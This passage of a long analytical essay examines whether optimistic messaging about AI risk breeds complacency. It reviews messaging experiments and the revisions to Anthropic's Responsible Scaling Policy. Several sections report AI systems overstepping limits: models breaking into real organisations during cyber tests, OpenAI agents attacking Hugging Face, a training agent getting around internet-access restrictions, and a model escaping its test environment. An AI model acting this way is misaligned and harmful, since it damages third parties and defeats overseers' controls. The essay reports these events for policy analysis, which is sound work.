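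Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) found some support for the opposite view in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal on support for mitigation policies*. They gave American adults information about different ways of removing carbon dioxide. Reading about carbon removal in general, or about two industrial methods, made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported emission cuts less. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not have this effect. In some groups the information also increased support in other ways, partly offsetting the loss. Some later experiments found a small drop in support, while others found no change or a rise.

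The two experiments differ in what they measured (contributions in one, stated support for policies in the other) and in how unpleasant the remedy sounded. Aerosols in the stratosphere are frightening, while a machine that cleans the air sounds harmless. This suggests that the effect of Karnofsky's message depends on which part people remember. The claim that ordinary effort might be enough sounds reassuring, like the machine. But his plan relies on AI systems that people barely trust to do the alignment research in the middle of an upheaval. That is closer to the aerosols, and a reader who took it in might well come away more worried. Short summaries of his view are probably more reassuring than the view itself, though nobody has tested this.

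Road safety is the classic case of risk compensation, and economists have argued about it for half a century. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks, so more pedestrian deaths and more accidents offset the lives saved inside cars. Other researchers disputed his data and methods. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than official estimates, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people more.

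A finding that drivers offset only part of the benefit of seat belts by driving less carefully counts against the assumption that people automatically take enough extra risk to cancel any safety they think they have gained. It cannot show that false reassurance is harmless, because a hopeful estimate, unlike a seat belt, does not itself protect anyone who becomes careless.

### What alarm does, and to whom

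A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm that will follow unless people act. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on fear appeals. On average, the messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the threat, and when they called for a one-time action rather than a repeated one.

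This result helps both sides. Alarm does not seem to paralyse people, though the reply from morale might suggest that it would. But an alarming message is more effective when it names a remedy. Karnofsky argues that the danger is grave and that many kinds of work would reduce it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the disaster conditional, and Soares hoped that humanity might "decide to do something else". Both combine alarm with a remedy, though the remedies differ, whereas "Death with dignity", on its face, offers none.

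Most fear appeals warn people of an avoidable danger to their own health. AI risk is more like climate change, where one person's effort hardly affects the result. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of eleven climate messages and exercises in 63 countries. The study separately measured belief, policy support, willingness to share information, and work on a tedious task that earned tree plantings. Gloomy messages meant to provoke negative emotions increased sharing the most. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but only slightly. None of the eleven increased work on the tedious task, and several reduced it.

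So alarm can spread a message without leading the people who receive it to do much. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment on American parents. Letters written by AI, as if from the future, made the parents feel more empathy with people living in 2050, but the preregistered analysis showed no detectable change in their support for climate policy or in related charitable giving. Both results count against critics who say Karnofsky's tone holds back effort, because a gloomier tone may not produce much more. They also count against Karnofsky if he expects better morale alone to produce more work.

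### Experiments on messages about AI

The experiment most relevant to the dispute comes from an Oxford master's dissertation, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control, and each of the other three read an article explaining that advanced AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

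The fearful article raised readers' sense of the danger most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. After the fearful article, 9% of readers gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would work better, which appears to explain at least part of its effect. Fear was also associated with more support for regulation, so the result doesn't show that fear is counterproductive.

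Readers of the fearful article, however, were the most supportive of a six-month pause on some AI development. Support tended to be higher among readers who felt afraid and lower among those who felt hopeful.

These results count against the original complacency charge, because the hopeful article seems to have raised concern about the risk and clearly increased support for regulation. Readers of either the hopeful or the fearful article also said they were slightly more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risk and discuss it. But the results fit the complaint in the November 2025 post quite well. Hope may make people less willing to support a halt, while leaving them at least as willing to support moderate measures. Whether that is harmful depends on whether moderate measures can work.

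The dissertation is weak evidence. It used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles may explain the results, as one reader pointed out. The survey measured opinions and intentions, not actions. The student, who had only a summer for the work, said she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses and asked people to interpret the results with some caution.

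Critics often say that talk about extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this related question in much larger experiments. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three preregistered studies of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

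The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third study, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second study, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction, but there was no such drop in the larger third study. Whichever headlines they read, people remained more convinced that AI would cause immediate harms than an existential disaster.

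Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken a common assumption behind the complacency charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and a message about one danger must use some of it up. Their study did not test the charge itself, because it did not examine reassurance about catastrophe. But if five headlines about the end of humanity move an answer by about a quarter of a point, one hopeful blog post probably moves most readers very little. A critic could reply that Anthropic's staff and the policymakers they meet hear the hopeful view many times over several years, which no survey experiment reproduces.

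Campaigners have been more interested in what makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, set out plans for such experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its larger British trial in March 2026 had similar results, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 participants to read about different harms from AI and scored each harm by how willing people were to act on it. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest at 14. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

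These results compare one kind of alarm with another, so they are weaker evidence against Soares than they first appear. Warnings about a data centre's use of water, or about children confiding in chatbots, are also alarming. They seem to work better because the harm is close and people can see how to fight it. Neither experiment tested the message that extinction is likely against the message that humanity might avoid it with ordinary effort. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares a London protest about extinction risk in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is striking but loose, since signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest.

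The same essay cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Talk of existential risk increased over the same period, according to the essay, so the figures fit the theory that people stop listening to repeated warnings at least as well as they fit the growing complacency a critic might see in them.

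More recent focus groups suggest that campaigners may not have to choose between warning about current harms and warning about future catastrophe. In July and August 2026, an American research firm showed messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all of them. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, and ended with future catastrophe. The tests had no control condition and recorded no actions by participants, so they offer campaigners only a hint and do not show how the messages affect effort.

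Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's answers before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard based on the book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human goals. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from broad ranges, so the median moved by one range, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

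| Prior knowledge of the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most. None of the ten experts became more worried and two became less so, though, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, two people are far too few to establish a trend. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a wish to please the speaker. Soares was also a co-author of the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and nobody asked what they did in the following weeks.

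### From the public to researchers, executives and policymakers

Almost all this evidence concerns members of the public, whereas the complacency charge is mainly about a few thousand people who build AI, fund safety research or write laws. One reason to expect these people to react differently is that they already know the arguments. The Harvard results suggest that a message is more likely to change the mind of someone new to them. An alignment researcher who has followed the dispute for ten years is unlikely to relax because Karnofsky put the chance of survival above 10%. Most of Karnofsky's readers in 2023 already had their own views.

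These groups also start with different estimates. Kestin and Soares compared their audience with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023, though that question did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. The researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% and their average was 16.2%. Karnofsky's roughly even odds of success are therefore a warning to most of these researchers.

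Surveys find similar gaps in attitudes to policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters rated large-scale risks to society from AI as more likely and more serious than AI experts did, although both groups favoured regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, and found that 66% of the public agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of AI researchers. Among the researchers, 66% disagreed with outright bans, compared with 41% of the public. A message that makes the public want regulation may therefore have less effect on researchers, who already seem warier of government restrictions.

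Incentives differ even more. A participant in an online survey gives up nothing by becoming worried, but a worried executive may have to delay a product. People probably accept reassurance more readily when it lets them do what they already wanted to do. The carbon removal experiment gives this a little support, since the message was more reassuring to conservatives, who in the United States tend to be less keen on climate policy. If the same is true of AI, experiments on the public will underestimate the effect of hopeful messages on executives. But an executive who wants to go ahead has plenty of other justifications, and might have done so without the reassurance.

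The evidence on policymakers is mostly anecdotal and supports blunt messages more than the studies of the public do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction when addressing the public, but it reports that ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Parliamentarians can act on an abstract danger by signing a statement or voting for a bill, so the message may leave them less helpless than ordinary voters. However, this is a report of one campaign's success, and it does not show how many parliamentarians would have responded to a more hopeful message.

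Institutions may also respond to messages in ways that surveys of individuals cannot detect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as humanlike, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi. It says their finding weighs against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hopeful talk may also affect institutions in this way. A ministry with one small AI team might assign it to testing standards because Anthropic's account made them sound sufficient, even if all its officials remained as worried as before.

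An experiment could test the charge more directly by giving machine-learning engineers or legislative staff Karnofsky's argument, a pessimist's reply or neither, then asking them how long to delay a risky release or which of several bills to support. The length of the delay would show whether readers had become less cautious, and the choice of bill would show whether they had only changed which remedy they preferred. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. It would still miss the effect on people who join an AI company after reading the argument and then spend years among colleagues who agree with it.

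## Whether the view lowered the safety standards developers set themselves

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) offers a better test than a survey, which cannot show how optimism about AI risk affects a company's rules. Anthropic released the policy's most disputed revision, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky led that revision and explained at length why he wanted it, so if optimism lowers the standards that developers set themselves, the effect should show there.

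### What Anthropic seemed to promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a policy. It named capabilities that would make a model dangerous and matched them with safeguards, in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A more capable model needed a higher tier, and if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

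Employees defended this as a firm promise. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that he was disappointed in such "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

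The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment conditional in principle. They add that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it.

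Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and it did so before version 3.0. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The company was already adjusting its requirements to what it could meet, which complicates the claim that a change of outlook was to blame for version 3.0.

### What changed in 2026

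In version 3.0 Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It dropped the general pledge to pause and moved its most demanding security standard, protection against states stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), into its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not keep up, but now starts from a lower level and promises to go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place.

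In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. In each, it must assess the overall danger from its models, including important ones it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself, and to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if they cost about the same.

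Four smaller revisions followed. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest on Anthropic's list in mid-November.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause or delay, with an exception if rivals go ahead | No general pledge; delay only with a clear lead | As in 3.0, plus a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
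| Protection against theft by states | Anthropic's own requirement at higher tiers | Recommendation to the industry | Recommendation to the industry |
| Threshold for automated AI research | Replacing an entry-level remote researcher; beyond that, a dramatic acceleration of progress | Two years of past progress in one year | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress |
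| Regular report on overall risk | No equivalent | Every three to six months | Every three to six months |
| Access to the unredacted report | No equivalent | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

The threshold for automated research matters most, because under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it determines whether a model counts as "highly capable". The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which is demanding. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year of progress amounts to a 9-fold increase in effective scale, a year at the doubled rate means an 81-fold increase. The one firm promise of delay that remains applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic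 risk. The obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes "significant responsibility" for the change. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 with the policy as his main focus, started pushing for the revision the next month, and led the drafting. In 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, he had helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop and promote the idea of such policies.

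He briefly connects the revision with his general view of AI risk. He writes that he aims to reduce risk at the margin, and that he does not model the situation with a "logistic success curve", on which developers either adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for or face almost certain disaster. He used the phrase more broadly in 2023, when he argued that humanity was not stuck at the bottom of the curve, but the point is the same. If small improvements help, a company should look for the most risk reduction it can get for each unit of "business pain". A pessimist who thinks small improvements are nearly worthless would find that a poor way to choose a safety policy.

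Most of his argument, though, is about what happened when Anthropic tried to follow the old policy.

Karnofsky considers ASL-3 a partial success. Part of it required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak, or trick into helping a novice make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers worked on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. Karnofsky thinks the policy helped even more with coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into products and keep their running costs low, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and made sure that partners selling the models ran the same filters. He doubts that busy people in so many departments would have co-operated without a publicly declared goal, but he is unsure that the result justified the effort. Habryka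 is more doubtful. He believes that anyone can jailbreak any current model with about ten hours of work, which would be little obstacle to a serious weapons project, though he says he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

The standards for the next tiers, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were far harder to meet. People at Anthropic generally understood them to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could plausibly be ready only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, which would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and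 hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His evidence is two cases at one company, and the goals for ASL-4 were also vaguer than those for ASL-3, so difficulty may not fully explain the loss of urgency.

A company also has a reason not to admit it has crossed a threshold when the consequences are very expensive. Karnofsky writes of "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure, but he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Anthropic's own statements suggest that its assessments left room for such pressure to have an effect. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling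 this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much as the threshold would have required, so this was not simply evasion.

Karnofsky's remaining reason is what he calls the "grey zone". The old policy required Anthropic to act once it could no longer make a good case that a risk was low. He had expected that at about the same point the company would be able to convince others that the risk was high, so that a pause would win governments' support. Anthropic's experience with the ASL-3 safeguards changed his mind. It activated them because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.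 He thinks a company that paused in this position would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm, while its rivals carried on.

A pessimist can accept that the grey zone exists and draw the opposite conclusion. If nobody can tell whether a product might kill a great many people, the usual answer is to keep it off the market until its maker can show it is safe. Karnofsky would like governments to impose something like this on the whole industry, and compares it to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He admits that in 2023 he overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

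Karnofsky's optimism may have had little to do with Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety policy. He published "Success without dignity" in March 2023 and promoted the stricter policies later that year. He says that between then and 2026 he changed his mind about how rigid commitments work. He denies that a rise in current risks or a sudden loss of faith in regulation prompted the rewrite. His distrust of incentives and thresholds doesn't depend on any particular estimate of the odds of catastrophe. Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, also called the old policy "obviously unworkable" given the company's aims and thought it was right to abandon it.

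The hopeful view had more influence on Anthropic's next decision. Once the company had concluded that it could not meet the higher tiers in time, it could either stop or change the requirement. Karnofsky rejected stopping partly because he thought rivals would not slow down and partly because he expects gradual improvements to be worth having. Someone who puts the chance of success at 2% without a radical change would see much less value in a company carrying on while improving its security a little every quarter. To that extent, the critics are right that his view of the odds helped shape the policy.

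### A broken promise and a lower standard

Much of the anger in February and March 2026 was about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements harder to reach, between companies and with governments. He compares it with an earlier impression, which he also had, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He writes that people made major life decisions because of that impression and that Anthropic did nothing to correct them. He now regards everything in the policy as a statement of intent. But he thanks the company for admitting the change in advance, and says that essentially nobody wants it to keep a senseless promise just because it made it.

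Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promised to do something safe and expensive later had always backed out when the time came. He made one exception, for Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board, but Google then broke its side of the deal.

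The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh more specifically accused Anthropic and its staff of using the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He thought the policy had certainly played some role in recruitment, and that he and many colleagues had shown poor judgement in presenting it as ironclad. He disputed the claim about regulation because he saw the commitments as a trial run for rules that legislators could later adopt. Hubinger maintained that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz did not think a plain reading of the original exchange supported Hubinger's account.

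If all of this is true, it shows that employees made a conditional policy sound unconditional. An extreme pessimist working for the company could have done the same, so it doesn't show that optimism lowered anyone's standards. Karnofsky is also an odd target for this complaint, since Habryka and Thomas say he was consistent from the start about how much such policies could promise.

The complaint about a lower standard does bear on the charge. Mowshowitz fears that without the threat of having to stop, Anthropic will invest too little in precautions, and that the new policy lets it excuse almost any risk by pointing to someone worse. "Reality does not grade on a curve," he writes. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and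 perhaps intervention by regulators. Williams and Freund expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic admits in a Risk Report that a risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

How much protection disappeared depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and many others seem to have agreed. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the company's commitments would force it to pause, and its estimate had fallen to about zero by the time Mowshowitz wrote. But a pledge can influence a company even if nobody expects the company to honour it in full. In Karnofsky's account of ASL-3, for example, staff worked hard to avoid falling short of a public standard.

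He replies that most of the old policy's force came from everybody at the company knowing that a goal was public and that its leaders supported it. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and bad performance reviews still give people a strong reason to meet the Roadmap's goals, though he concedes that the prospect of having to stop training new models was a stronger incentive. There is now a little evidence on this. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and said it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, ahead of schedule. By April it had also launched the ambitious security research projects it had planned, although launching a project is much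 easier than completing one. Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own results, as Williams and Freund had warned it would. The results suggest that the company still does difficult safety work without the threat of a pause, but they cannot show that it will do work that would seriously delay a model.

The revision could also lower standards at other companies. Eleven have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, many modelled on it, and Williams and Freund fear that some will drop their own promises without adding Risk Reports or anything comparable. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier developer would have made a significant unilateral pause because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in other companies admitting this too. He hopes that outsiders will compare the reports and put pressure on companies with poor ones. That will only happen if outsiders care, and he says that general concern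 is lower than he had hoped.

Forum commenters were particularly concerned about the message to regulators. Karnofsky thought officials might conclude that safety recommendations need not be taken seriously if the companies making them do not follow them, or that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation. He considered both conclusions mostly true and thought he should not keep a bad policy to hide the truth. One reader wished he had given the statement that "we can't leave this up to the companies" more than a single sentence deep in a very long post. Another, I.M.J. McInnis, objected that he treated political will as a fact Anthropic has to accept. McInnis wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable, rather than opening essay after essay by dismissing it.

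I think McInnis's objection is the strongest form of the complacency charge in this episode. It is consistent with Williams and Freund's finding that Anthropic campaigned for regulation less forcefully than its own argument required. A company that loosens its rules because governments will not act bears some responsibility for that inaction if its chief executive has been telling governments that a pause is not worth considering. But the objection is mainly about Amodei's public writing, and only indirectly about Karnofsky's estimate of the odds.

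In a November 2026 essay, Amodei went further and called for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is close to what many people thought Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do on its own.

### What developers did without a pledge

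In the months after the revision, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed some of their work. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

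OpenAI's pauses also began after a break-in, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around the company's restrictions on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. About a week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

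These decisions show that a company can slow down at real cost without a general promise to do so. They are poor evidence that standards held, because most of them came after the systems had attacked someone. The 2023 policy was meant to have safeguards ready before a model became dangerous. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that, since OpenAI seems to have kept the model from the public because of a test result. But it did so after a summer of embarrassing incidents, and nobody can say whether it would have taken the same result as seriously in May.

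The old pledge would not necessarily have prevented the break-ins, though. They happened during testing, and the old policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which it listed only as a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic removed even that reference in version 3.0, without explanation, about two months before the first break-in by one of its models. A critic can fairly call the removal a misjudgement, but it is harder to argue that keeping the reference would have led someone to configure the tests properly.

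OpenAI's conduct also makes it harder to blame Karnofsky's view. He worked at Anthropic and had no role in OpenAI's rules, yet the two companies behaved similarly. Both went ahead until something went wrong, then stopped particular activities for a few weeks. Commercial pressure would explain this equally well at both companies.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is better evidence for the company's defenders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident or risk had prompted the six-week delay. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against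 misuse were too weak, and that it was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related work. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to develop its successors.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, begins with an argument much like Karnofsky's. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and societies do. He combines this hopeful premise with a decision to slow down, contrary to the complacency charge. But he still rejects the pessimists' remedy, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

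The timing makes Amodei's motives hard to read. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November in the largest public offering on record. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the safety community had gone from close ally to mounting critic. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but the share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have decided that caution was good for the business, or may have been reacting to something else. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended and importantly costly pause. The six-week pause is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought ASL-4 might require, but Amodei calls it substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

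If he is right about how close the companies are, the one firm promise of delay in version 3.4 may never apply, because Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. This could matter soon, because shortly before the November announcement, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That resembles the policy's threshold of a doubled rate of progress, although the threshold applies to capabilities as a whole and to a baseline without significant help from AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy in the same month, but it is too weak a source to establish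 whether that part was this threshold.

Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Under version 3.4, he and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about whether to go ahead.

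## Whether the view justifies building frontier models

People who argue over Anthropic's safety policy take for granted that the company builds frontier models. The charge that optimism justifies racing is about the earlier decision to build them. If careful work can prevent a catastrophe, it matters who builds the most powerful systems, and people who fear AI have a reason to do it themselves.

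### Anthropic's case for taking part

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gives the company's reasons for building frontier models and describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely good enough to prevent catastrophe. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

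Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, where it would find safe ways to train powerful AI and get others to use them. In the optimistic scenario, little depended on what the company did. In the pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety techniques were failing and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario was real, but said it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be real until it had enough evidence otherwise. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed.

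The case for Anthropic rests on the belief that the outcome of AI is still open and that careful work can change it. Karnofsky argued for much the same belief. People who are sure that AI will go badly should not build it at all, and there would be little reason to found a safety company if a good outcome were certain.

Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that careful work requires frontier models, though this is not obvious. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI models debate each other in front of a judge, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence. Paying for access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers need to retrain models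 and examine their internal workings.

Anthropic admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off. It did not want safety research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also did not want safety researchers to work only on systems far behind the frontier. It said it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing anything to the public.

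Karnofsky gave a more commercial version of the argument two years later in the interview with Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said a competitive company is much better placed than anyone else to do three things. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt. It can make responsibility an advantage in recruiting, so that rivals have to compete on it. And it can tell the world how the most powerful models behave, whatever its rivals do. A few years earlier, he had been unsure whether a company could do all this and stay competitive. By the time of the interview, he thought Anthropic was managing it, but said this might not last.

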